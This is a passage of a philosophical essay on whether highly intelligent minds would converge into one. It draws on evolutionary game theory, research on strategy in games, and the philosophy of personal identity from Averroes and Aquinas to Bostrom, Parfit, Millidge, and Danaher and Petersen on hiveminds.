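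The mix can also disappear once the animals can tell their roles apart. Suppose every contest is between the owner of a territory and an intruder, and an animal is equally likely to be either. If everyone follows the rule "fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder", nobody gets hurt and each animal averages 1. An animal that always fights averages only 0.5 in this population, because it gains 2 against each intruder but loses an average of 1 against each owner. One that never fights also averages 0.5. The rule is therefore stable. All the animals have the same policy, even though owners and intruders behave differently.

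But the opposite rule, under which owners retreat and intruders fight, is also stable if ownership makes no other difference. Two separate populations could settle on opposite rules, and competition within each would maintain its rule. Maynard Smith and Parker compare this with ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos, which all move fast over open plains but in very different ways. Competition could therefore make the members of each population more alike without reducing the differences between populations.

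### Variety among strong players

Games give some evidence about whether variety lasts at high levels of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, each of which beats the next. Such a circle is possible because players can use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then deliberately lose to some opponents and beat others. These strategies are weak, because a strong player wouldn't lose on purpose.

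Czarnecki and colleagues propose that games of skill are shaped like a spinning top, with skill as the height and the number of circles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) as the width. The top is widest at a fairly low level of skill, where style often decides games between equally skilled players. Near the tip, style matters less and the better player usually wins. The researchers found this shape in nine games, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in human games from two chess servers.

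This is better evidence for convergence than the hawks and doves are for variety, because it concerns skill directly. But the researchers chose games that people find interesting, and people tend to lose interest in a game if practice doesn't help them win. Nobody chose economies or ecosystems this way. The width also measures only who beats whom, not how the players think.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviour and internal design separately in competing computer programs. The programs played Core War, a game in which they share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model repeatedly modified programs to find one that did well against the champions of earlier rounds. The researchers ran this process 96 times from different starting programs and tested the champions against 317 programs written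 by people.

Over the rounds, the champions became able to match or beat more of these opponents. Champions from different runs also came to perform more similarly against each opponent, but their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and it was slowing so much that full convergence would take an enormous number of rounds.

Part of the convergence may come from how the researchers measured it. They described a program's behaviour by its scores against the human programs, and scores have a maximum. As programs do well against more opponents, more of their scores approach that maximum and so become alike, just as pupils with nearly full marks in every subject have similar marks to each other. The lasting variety in the code is more surprising, because the same language model wrote all of it.

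### Copying every strategy

Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent agent could use any strategy that a less intelligent one can, and others besides. Writers on AI call this *strategy stealing*. People can't outrun cheetahs or outswim dolphins, for example, but they can build cars and submarines that do. If strategy stealing always works, greater intelligence is an advantage whatever the rest of the population does. A mix like that of hawks and doves would then collapse, leaving only the most intelligent kind of mind.

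But knowing every strategy isn't always enough. Suppose a clever newcomer joins the population of half hawks and half doves. It recognises both types, so it attacks doves and retreats from hawks. It averages 1 per contest, twice as much as the others, and its kind spreads. When two newcomers meet, they toss a coin for the prize. Doves now gain only when they meet each other, and they die out.

The hawks survive because they take the whole prize from every newcomer they meet, so they do well when newcomers are common. The population settles at half hawks and half newcomers. The newcomers also know how to fight, but hawks succeed because everyone can see that they never retreat. An agent that always does the sensible thing can't copy that unless it makes itself unable to retreat, which would turn it into a hawk.

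Strategy stealing also requires that intelligence use very few resources. If recognising an opponent reduced the first newcomer's payoff by 0.6 per contest, it would average only 0.4, less than the hawks and doves, and its kind wouldn't spread. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Computing may come to need far fewer resources than that, but an agent can always use the same resources for something else, and competition stops favouring further intelligence once they would bring a greater benefit elsewhere.

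Some strategies work only for agents in a particular position. A merchant who owns the only harbour can charge every ship that uses it. A more intelligent merchant without a harbour could make the same decisions and earn nothing. Similarly, if animals follow the rule that owners fight and intruders retreat, ownership can settle a contest between equally able rivals. A strategy's success can also depend on history, since a plan that made the first online bookshop rich may bankrupt the hundredth.

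A more intelligent agent also may not be better at everything. Someone with an IQ of 145 won't necessarily beat someone with an IQ of 130 at every mental task. Strategy stealing is more plausible for software, because a system that lacks a skill might train or build a specialist that has it.

Weaker agents could also join forces. Millidge distinguishes between being more powerful than any other agent and being more powerful than all the others combined. An agent in the first position may still have to bargain with the rest. It might reach the second if it grew quickly enough, or if its rivals couldn't agree.

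### The value of independent minds

If one agent does become dominant, whether it gains from absorbing or replacing the others depends on the *internalization gap*, the benefit that separate minds provide and a single mind couldn't reproduce within itself. If the gap is zero, independent minds have no lasting advantage, but if it is large, a world with many minds may do better than a world with one.

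Such a benefit could come from independent errors. If nine judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time. Nine identical copies of one judge, looking at the same evidence, would be right only 60% of the time, because they would all make the same mistakes. Independent minds may also try ideas that a central planner would never have thought worth exploring.

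A dominant mind could try to get the same benefits by training its parts on different evidence and letting them disagree. If this worked, the gap would be small, but only because the mind had kept its parts different.

Being large also has disadvantages. Millidge asks why no ancient empire grew until it ruled the world, since each conquest brought resources for the next one. A pharaoh had to rely on generals who might rebel and officials who might keep the taxes. A software mind could instead send copies of itself and exchange thoughts with them directly, so Millidge thinks much larger minds might form. But if each copy wanted to survive, the copies could still come into conflict.

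### One system with many minds inside it

Even if a single system took over, its parts could be very different. The cells of a human body start with nearly the same genes and work together, but a nerve cell, a liver cell and a red blood cell differ greatly in structure and function. They can specialise because other cells do the rest of the work, whereas a bacterium has to find food, defend itself and reproduce on its own.

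Each human mind, like a bacterium, has to deal with almost everything that happens to it, whereas a mind inside a larger system might only ever have to design valves or predict the weather in one valley. Millidge expects such systems to allow far more specialisation than exists today. A takeover by one system could therefore increase the variety of mental states if its parts have minds, though those parts might not count as separate individuals.

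The system would have to keep its parts working for it. Cells sometimes start multiplying for themselves, which is how cancer begins, and Millidge suggests that a part of a large mind might do the same. Minds might instead merge for a project and separate afterwards. The cells of some slime moulds do something similar. They live separately until food runs short, then gather into one body to reproduce and spread.

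### Distance

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of any system can communicate. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, and a processor that performs a billion steps per second would complete about 40 million of them in that time. If a planet-sized mind thought at electronic speeds, each region would have to do most of its thinking without input from the far side. The faster the regions processed information, the more steps they would complete during the delay.

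Millidge considers a mind the size of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of machines around a star that captures its light. If the shell were as wide as Earth's orbit, a signal would take about 17 minutes to cross it. The whole mind could still think one thought, but very slowly. To settle another star system, it would have to send out a successor that could act for years without instructions.

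Distant parts of a realm can stay united even when messages between them are slow. European empires could govern colonies that letters took months to reach because their officials mostly shared the same aims. Millidge thinks the size of a unified realm would depend on how reliably a mind could build successors that kept its goals. If it could do this perfectly, even very distant parts might want the same things, though their different experiences would still leave them in different mental states.

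### What evolution has repeated

The history of life on Earth is the longest record of how competition affects minds. Apes, crows and octopuses all solve problems their ancestors probably never faced. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, New Caledonian crows make hooks to pull insects out of wood, and some octopuses carry coconut shells to hide in later. The last common ancestor of apes and crows lived about 320 million years ago. Their common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a simple, worm-like animal. Biologists call the separate evolution of similar traits *convergent evolution*.

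In a 2004 review, the biologists Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that apes and members of the crow family can both reason about causes, adapt what they know to new situations, imagine things that aren't present and plan ahead. Emery and Clayton thought both groups had evolved these abilities because they faced similar ecological and social problems, although the two groups' brains are built very differently.

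An ape's cortex is a folded, layered sheet of nerve cells, while much of a crow's forebrain consists of dense clusters of cells. An octopus has about 500 million nerve cells, roughly two thirds of them in its arms, which can carry out some movements without the brain. The animals' social lives also differ. Chimpanzees live in groups and crows often form long partnerships. Most octopuses live alone and die within a few years, so the need to keep track of friends and rivals probably didn't select for their intelligence.

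*The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis* relies on the similarities between these animals. It argues that natural selection would be unlikely to keep arriving at similar intelligences if the space of possible intelligences were large and complicated.

The argument is weaker because evolution has covered only part of the range of possible minds. All three groups inherited nerve cells that work in much the same way, and all of them had to find hidden food and avoid predators on the same planet. The choice of which animals to count is also biased. People recognise intelligence most easily when it resembles their own, and researchers often test for it with puzzles that a human would understand. An animal with a very different kind of intelligence might fail these tests and so not be counted.

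Biologists disagree about how much of this history would happen again. Stephen Jay Gould, in *Wonderful Life* (1989), imagined replaying the tape of life from an early point. He thought small accidents would send evolution down a different path, and anything like human intelligence would be unlikely to appear. Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly arrives at the same solutions, such as camera-like eyes, because few others work well. He thought something like human intelligence was nearly inevitable.

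Conway Morris can cite several groups of animals that solve problems and use tools, while Gould's side can reply that only one lineage has produced writing and telescopes and that most living things have no brain. Each side could be right about different abilities.

Nobody can replay the history of animals, but Richard Lenski has done something similar with bacteria. In 1988 he started twelve populations from the same ancestor and gave them all the same food. All twelve evolved to grow faster. After more than 30,000 generations, one of them also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the beginning. Lenski's team had frozen samples along the way, so they could restart that population from earlier points. The ability evolved again mainly in bacteria from later samples, which suggests that it depended on earlier chance mutations.

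## If two minds are in the same state, is there still more than one?

If the other premises were true and two extremely intelligent minds reached exactly the same state, the identity premise implies that they would stop being separate individuals. Nobody would say this about two bacteria in a flask, however alike they were. Someone who accepts the premise must think that minds are different in this respect, and Averroes argued that they are.

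### One intellect for everyone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ibn Rushd [Averroes]*, Averroes accepted three propositions that seem to contradict each other. He held that human beings can think abstractly, for example about stones in general, and that human beings are bodies. But he also held that no body can think abstractly, because a power that can understand every kind of body can't itself be a body.

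Averroes's solution was that people perceive, imagine and remember with their own brains, but a single eternal intellect, separate from all bodies, does the abstract thinking. When a girl imagines several stones, her images give this intellect what it needs to think about stones in general. Averroes held that the thought still counts as hers, because she controls the images that trigger it. He had once called the idea of a shared intellect "repulsive", and accepted it only after long reflection.

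He still had to explain why everyone shares one intellect instead of having one each. Part of his answer was that a teacher couldn't pass on knowledge unless the teacher and the pupil literally shared a concept. His followers had a more elaborate argument:

1. A teacher and a pupil who both know what a stone is understand the same thing.
2. Suppose they have separate intellects, each with its own concept of a stone. There are then two concepts of the same kind.
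3. Whenever there are two things of the same kind, an intellect can understand what they have in common. So there is something further to understand, which the two concepts share.
4. If the teacher and the pupil have separate concepts of that as well, those two concepts also have something in common, and so on without end.
5. An endless series of this kind is impossible, so there is only one concept, and only one intellect that contains it.

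This argument applies to dull people as much as to brilliant ones, and it leaves everyone with their own sensations and memories, so it isn't yet a claim that minds converge as they become more intelligent. Averroes came closer to that claim in his account of human perfection. He seems to have thought that people who fully master the sciences unite with a higher intellect and in some sense become eternal. He also held that if any part of the soul outlives the body, there can be only one such soul, because only bodies make one soul distinct from another.

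### "This singular man understands"

The theologian Thomas Aquinas attacked the theory in *De unitate intellectus contra Averroistas* (1270). He starts from the fact that "this singular man understands", since nobody would ask what an intellect is unless they understood something themselves.

Aquinas argues that Averroes can't explain how an individual man understands. When an animal looks at a coloured wall, the wall's colour is present in the animal's sight, but only the animal sees. In the same way, if a separate intellect uses a man's images, the intellect understands the images and the man understands nothing.

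A defender of Averroes could object that a wall is passive, whereas people control what they imagine. But control isn't enough, because someone can steer a telescope from another room and decide what an astronomer sees without seeing the stars.

Aquinas answers the argument about concepts by distinguishing what people understand from the means by which they understand it. The teacher and the pupil both understand the nature of stone, which belongs to stones and not to anyone's mind. Each understands it through their own concept and in their own act of thinking. Similarly, two photographs of the Eiffel Tower show the same tower but are still two photographs. The endless series never starts, because the concept isn't normally what the teacher and the pupil understand.

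The pupil also doesn't need to receive the teacher's concept. Aquinas compares teaching to medicine. A doctor helps the patient's body heal itself rather than transferring health to it, and a teacher similarly helps the pupil reach knowledge through the pupil's own reasoning.

He adds that nothing in his opponents' argument depends on the thinkers being human. If it worked, there would be only one intellect in the whole universe, God's. His opponents couldn't accept this because they believed in many intellects above the human level.

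Aquinas's distinction explains how two minds could agree about everything and still be two. But he assumes that the teacher and the pupil are different people. A defender of the identity premise can ask what would make them two people if they were alike in every respect.

### Two iron spheres

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that no two things are exactly alike. This principle, the *identity of indiscernibles*, has a short statement in logic:

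$$\forall F\,(Fx \leftrightarrow Fy)\rightarrow x=y$$

In words, if x and y have all the same properties, they are the same thing. The converse is uncontroversial, since a thing can't differ from itself.

Whether the principle is true depends on what counts as a property. If "being this very coin" counts, the principle is trivially true, because no other coin has that property. If only a thing's own qualities count, such as its size and material, the principle is a stronger claim. Leibniz liked to tell of a gentleman who searched a garden for two identical leaves and found none. Electrons are a harder case because they all have the same mass and charge. Philosophers of physics disagree about whether the principle applies to them.

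A more moderate version of the principle also counts a thing's relations to other things. In 1952 the philosopher Max Black described a universe that seems to refute even this version. It contains only two iron spheres, exactly alike and, say, two kilometres apart. Each sphere is two kilometres from a sphere just like it. Neither is on the left, because nothing else exists to determine which side is left. The spheres therefore share all their qualities and relations, but there are two of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, Black's example set much of the agenda for later work on the principle.

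A follower of Leibniz can object that Black assumes there are two spheres. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1975 that a universe with one sphere might fit the same description if its space curved back on itself. A traveller who left the sphere and went straight ahead for two kilometres would reach what looked like a second, identical sphere but was the same one. But two spheres in ordinary space also seem possible, and that universe would contain twice as much iron.

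Unlike the objects in Black's universe, real minds have different surroundings, so even if two of them were exactly alike inside, one could be closer to Paris. Even if the moderate version of Leibniz's principle were true, then, it wouldn't imply that they were one mind. The identity premise requires the stronger claim that minds are one if they are exactly alike inside.

Two coins in the same state are still two coins. A library with two copies of *Emma*, however, has two books but only one novel. A defender of the identity premise (that minds in the same state are one mind) can say that a mind is like the novel, and that two brains in the same state are like the two books.

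### Two brains, one experience?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains that are identical atom for atom, each of which would produce the same experience if it existed alone. He calls the view that there are two experiences *Duplication*, and the view that there is only one *Unification*. He treats the number of persons as a separate question, because one person might have two identical experiences, or two persons might share one.

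The comparison with novels suggests a case for Unification. A second copy of *Emma* adds nothing to the story, and perhaps a second brain in the same state adds nothing to what is felt. If an experience is nothing more than what it is like to have it, then nothing distinguishes two experiences that are exactly alike. Nobody could tell from the experience itself which of the two brains was producing it.

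The philosopher Arnold Zuboff, the only author Bostrom could find who had explicitly defended Unification, gives another argument for it. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. A surgeon swaps a small part of one brain for the matching part of the other, and repeats this until all the matter has changed ends. If you start as the brain on the left, you don't seem to move to the right at any single step, yet all your brain's original matter ends up on the right. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends from the beginning.

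Bostrom replies that there could be two streams of experience throughout, one at each end of the table. Whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed where they were and exchanged their matter, there are two of them. The same puzzle arises for two identical ships that exchange planks one at a time, and nobody concludes that there was only ever one ship.

Several of Bostrom's arguments concern the consequences of Unification. If it is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so there seems to be no reason to object to making the copy. But it is hard to believe that torturing a person would be less wrong if an exact copy of their brain already existed elsewhere.

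Such copies may well exist. If the universe is infinite and matter keeps forming new arrangements at random, every possible state of a human brain will almost certainly occur somewhere. If Unification is true, every possible pain would then exist no matter what anyone did, so nobody could cause or prevent any pain.

Duplication doesn't completely remove this difficulty. If infinitely many brains are already in pain, one more doesn't make the number any larger. But supporters of Duplication can at least say that a torturer causes an experience that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

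An infinite universe also creates a problem about evidence. Astronomers have measured the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 kelvin. In such a universe, some observers will see a reading of 3.1 because of a faulty instrument or a hallucination. On Duplication, experiences of the correct figure are far more common, so seeing 2.7 is good evidence that the temperature is about 2.7 kelvin. On Unification, each exact experience exists only once, however many brains produce it, so experiences of the correct figure might not outnumber experiences of a wrong one.

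Unification also makes a person's experience depend on brains that have no contact with their own. In Bostrom's example, your brain starts to produce new experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stops at 10:34, when it enters one that already exists elsewhere. Someone who accepted Unification could say that both brains produce the same experience, so yours doesn't start or stop. But because of a brain with no connection to yours, your brain would still add nothing to the world's experience after 10:34.

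The two views give very different results for the moral importance of copies. Suppose each of the minds below has an hour-long headache.

| Minds with a headache | Hours of pain on Duplication | Hours of pain on Unification |
|---|---|---|
| One mind | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 minds, all exactly alike | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 minds, each of which also hears a different faint click | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If Unification is true, someone could eliminate 999 hours of pain by silencing the clicks, without easing anyone's headache. This is a good reason to prefer Duplication. But some people dislike that, if Duplication is true, the easiest way to add a great deal of happiness might be to copy one happy mind over and over. A person who would rather have a thousand different happy lives than a thousand identical ones can accept Duplication and still think variety is valuable in itself.

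### When one becomes two

If Duplication is true, one experience must become two at some point while a mind is being copied. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a program that has experiences. Someone pictures a flat surface that divides every wire lengthwise into two halves. She then slides a thin sheet of insulation into each wire along that surface, and finally moves the halves apart. After she has done the same with all the other components, there are two complete computers running the same program.

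Imagining a surface doesn't change a wire, and moving the halves apart only changes the distance between them. The second stream of experience must therefore begin when she inserts the insulation. Before that, if one half of a wire had been blocked, current could have flowed through the other half. Afterwards, a change in one computer no longer affects the other.

Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends crucially on something like this independence. If the insulation sometimes lets a signal through, he thinks there can in some cases be a fractional number of experiences, between one and two.

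On this account, two minds that became exactly alike would still be two, as long as either could change without the other.

### Branching lives

Two identical experiences could still belong to one person, so counting experiences doesn't settle who has them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that personal identity matters less than we tend to think. On his view, as Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* summarises it, no soul or special part of the brain makes someone the same person they were ten years ago. Only a chain of overlapping memories, beliefs and intentions connects the earlier and later person.

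Parfit's best-known evidence comes from cases in which the chain branches. Suppose a surgeon transplants each half of a woman's brain into a new body, and two people wake up who both remember her life and want to carry on with her plans. If only one half had survived, most people would say that she had survived too, and it would be strange if she died because the other half also survived. But she can't be just one of them, because both have an equal claim. She also can't be both, because then they would be the same person, even though one may soon be living in Rome and the other in Oslo.

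Parfit concludes that neither of them is the original woman, because one person can't be identical to two, but that she has lost nothing important. He argues that what matters in survival is the continuity of a mental life, which can continue in two people at once.

For copies, this means that losing one may be less serious than an ordinary death. If an accident destroyed one copy a second after the copying, the other would still have almost all the same memories and plans. But even if Parfit is right, two copies who each had a headache before the accident had two headaches between them, not one.

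In Parfit's examples, the woman's mental states cause those of her successors. Minds that converge from separate starting points need not have this causal link. If a stranger on another planet happened to reach exactly the woman's state of mind on the day she died, none of her thoughts would have caused any of the stranger's. On Parfit's account, the stranger would be very like the woman but not a continuation of her.

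Complete convergence would also require false or missing memories. A nurse and a sailor can be in exactly the same mental state only if they have the same memories. Either at least one of them seems to remember a life she never led, or both have lost every memory that would distinguish them. In both cases they know their own past less accurately, which would usually make them worse at achieving their goals.

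The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks Parfit overlooks a practical reason for treating a person as a unit. Someone may want both to go home and to stay at a party, but she has one body and has to settle on one plan. On this view, two identical minds would be separate agents if each had its own body to direct. Danaher and Petersen point out that Korsgaard's argument depends on present technology. If one mind could direct many bodies, we could no longer count agents by counting bodies.

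### One subject from the start

Zuboff's argument about the two brains was part of his case for a much more radical conclusion, that in all conscious life "there is only one person". In his view, an experience is mine simply because it has the quality of being mine, and every experience has this quality for whoever has it. A pain in someone else's tooth would therefore be mine in the same sense as a pain in my own, even though I don't remember it or feel it alongside my other experiences.

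On this view, convergence couldn't reduce the number of subjects, because there has only ever been one. A roomful of very different people would already be one subject, and making them more intelligent or more alike would change only what that subject experienced. Zuboff therefore agrees with the conclusion of the argument for convergence, but his view doesn't support the steps that lead to it.

There is also good reason to doubt his conclusion. Every place is "here" to someone in it, but that doesn't mean there is only one place. The word "mine" may work the same way, picking out a different owner depending on who is thinking it.

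Even if Zuboff were right about subjects, a single subject could have many experiences. A subject with a thousand headaches would be a thousand times worse off, in that respect, than a subject with one.

### Individuality as information

Millidge suggests defining a mind's individuality as the information in it that its environment and function don't determine, which makes individuality a matter of degree. He compares the theory of relativity with a Dolly Parton song. If Einstein hadn't discovered relativity, someone else would probably have arrived at much the same theory within a decade or two, because the theory has to fit the world. Nobody else would have written exactly the same song, because a great many songs could have pleased the same listeners.

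In a simple case, we can measure this information by counting alternatives. If N equally likely designs would suit a mind's environment and function equally well, the number of bits needed to specify the actual one is

$$I=\log_2 N$$

In the earlier example, 10 constraints on 20 choices left 1,024 possible designs, so a mind with one of those designs has 10 bits of individuality. A mind would have no individuality if the constraints left only one design.

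Millidge counts leftover information only if it lasts over time and helps predict what the mind will do. This excludes the unread files of random digits mentioned earlier and any brief fluctuation in the mind's circuits, but it might include a lasting preference for working at night.

The convergence claim is most likely to be true under this definition. If the requirements of intelligence determined everything about a mind, that mind would have no individuality in Millidge's sense. There could still be more than one such mind, just as a factory can make a thousand rivets from a specification that determines everything important about them.

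The amount of individuality also depends on what we include in the environment. If we include only a woman's climate and job, her environment determines almost nothing about her. If we include her genes, her parents and everything that ever happened to her, it may determine everything about her, which would leave her no individuality. Millidge admits the definition is still rough. It needs a principle for deciding which facts belong to the person and which to her surroundings.

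To deal with copies, Millidge distinguishes an individual as a *type* from its *instances*. The type is the policy, and an instance is a particular mind that follows it and has its own history. Two copies of AIXI may respond differently to the same puzzle if only one has solved it before, but they are still instances of one type. Millidge says the same of two conversations with a language model whose internal settings don't change. If a mind's policy changes as it learns, as a person's does, its copies can gradually become different types.

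Millidge also suggests that individuality in a deeper sense requires *sovereignty*. A mind is sovereign over some part of itself if nobody else can rewrite that part at will. He imagines a system that creates many smaller minds for its own purposes. These might differ greatly from each other, but if the larger system could predict and change everything about them, he would regard them as parts of its individuality rather than as full individuals. This fits the common feeling that brainwashing takes away something more important than a person's opinions.

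### Two minds in separate rooms

Suppose two exactly similar minds are in exactly similar rooms, both hoping that someone will open the door. They are instances of one type, but if Bostrom is right, there are two experiences, because a noise in one room would disturb only the mind in that room.

It is less clear how much individuality they have. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe everything about one of these minds that its environment and function don't determine. Describing the other takes hardly any more, because we can say "the same again, in the other room". It makes more sense to say that the type of mind they share has a million bits of individuality and that there are two instances of it. If we instead counted each mind as part of the other's environment, neither would have any individuality left. A person could then lose her individuality because a copy of her came into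 existence in a distant galaxy, which is as odd as her pain ceasing to count for the same reason.

Whether a mind is sovereign depends on what others can do to it, so two minds can't gain or lose sovereignty just by becoming alike. If nobody can rewrite either mind, both are sovereign. If a technician outside can rewrite the mind in the left-hand room but not the one in the right-hand room, only the right-hand mind is sovereign, even though the two are exactly alike inside.

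The two minds also have different interests. Each thinks "I am in this room", but, as with Lewis's two gods, each is thinking about a different place. If a fire started in the left-hand room, only the mind in that room would need to get out.

Two minds in the same state would not stay alike for long unless someone took great care to keep them so. If a visitor opened the door to one mind's room, that mind would see a face while the other was still waiting. If there had been only one mind before that, we would have to say that the visitor created a second by opening a door. It is simpler to say that there were two from the start and they are no longer alike.

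### Becoming alike and being joined

People who expect very intelligent minds to become one may be thinking of connected minds rather than similar ones. The left and right halves of a human brain do somewhat different things, but a thick bundle of nerve fibres joins them, and they normally work as one mind. The two minds in their white rooms are exactly alike, but they can't communicate, and neither knows that the other exists.

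Danaher and Petersen's essay is about joining. They call a group a *hivemind* in the broad sense if its members together form a further agent that matters morally, as some couples and companies may already do. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the group and no longer matter separately. Danaher and Petersen think the difference is one of degree and that people can join in two ways:

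- *Rational unity* means sharing beliefs, desires, intentions and decisions.
- *Phenomenological unity* means sharing experiences, so that in some sense several people see or feel the same thing.

A well-run orchestra has some rational unity, but its members don't feel each other's sore fingers. Two people whose nerves were connected might feel the same toothache and still disagree about whether to see a dentist.

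Danaher and Petersen don't try to settle whether complete hiveminds are possible. They mention early experiments that sent signals from one brain to another, and a proposal for an artificial extension of the brain that would connect several people. They mainly want to show that a hivemind could be desirable, and they give four arguments:

- **Intimacy.** Friends and lovers want to know each other fully, but each has to guess what the other feels. Sharing experiences directly would remove this barrier.
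- **Problem-solving.** Science already depends on large teams, and sometimes no single member understands the whole of a paper. Closer unity might help people solve problems that are beyond them now.
- **Impartiality.** Belief in a separate self encourages people to favour themselves. Parfit found that he cared more about others once he gave it up, and many Buddhists have thought the same.
- **Meaning.** Many people find meaning in belonging to something larger than themselves. A member of a hivemind might also live on in it, much as a company can outlive its founders.

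An obvious objection to the argument from intimacy is that intimacy seems to need two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that a partial union would leave both people in existence, and that it is unclear why separateness should be essential anyway. A couple who merged completely would have no secrets from each other, but neither could be glad that the other had chosen to confide in them.

Joining a hivemind also doesn't guarantee impartiality. The hivemind would have no reason to favour one member over another, but it could be entirely selfish towards outsiders, as a close family can be. The argument works fully only if everyone belongs to the same hivemind.

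The case for joining minds to solve problems is stronger, as long as the members contribute different things. Two surgeons with the same skills who shared every thought would know no more than one of them, while a surgeon and an engineer might design a better artificial heart. If the members became completely alike, they would lose this benefit.

### Autonomy

Danaher and Petersen agree that nobody should have to join a hivemind against their will. They consider the objection that consent to joining would be invalid, like consent to becoming a slave. They reply that a slave loses her freedom while remaining a separate person who suffers from the loss. Someone in a partial hivemind could keep enough individuality to have a right to leave. Someone who dissolved completely would be more like someone choosing euthanasia, and if people can validly choose to die, they can validly choose to dissolve.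 They advise trying a moderate form before doing anything irreversible.

A right to leave protects people only if they can still want to leave. If the other members can change someone's wishes, they can also remove her wish to leave. She would stay willingly, but her willingness would not be evidence that staying was good for her. A moderate trial has the same weakness if it gives others access to the part of her mind that judges the trial. Members would need something like Millidge's sovereignty, at least over the decision to leave, and a complete merger would take that away.

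Regimes that put the group above the individual have killed millions of people, which is another reason for caution. Danaher and Petersen answer that those regimes had other aims, such as economic equality or ethnic purity, and used force on people who remained separate individuals. This fairly distinguishes hiveminds from dictatorships, but leaders could still use the promise of unity as an excuse for force.

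### The value of variety

Danaher and Petersen reply to three main objections, about history, consent and how hard it is to give up individualism. None of the three is about the value of variety. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of variety in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all, and that society learns how to live well by letting people try "experiments in living". Some people also value variety for its own sake. They might, for example, regret the loss of a language even if all its speakers had learned another.

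Hiveminds wouldn't necessarily destroy variety. Danaher and Petersen count any group of two or more as a society, so there could be thousands of small hiveminds with different ways of life. A member might also gain experiences that no separate person could have, such as hearing a concert as the violinist and the audience at once. But rational unity requires members to share beliefs and aims, so the more complete it is, the less they can disagree with each other.

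A single hivemind for all of humanity would be a greater loss. Danaher and Petersen argue that we should be open to hiveminds because moral views have varied widely between cultures and periods, and many that once seemed obvious, such as the acceptance of slavery, now seem terrible. But people could question slavery partly because some of them lived and thought differently from their neighbours. If everyone had belonged to one mind that approved of slavery, nobody would have been outside it to object.
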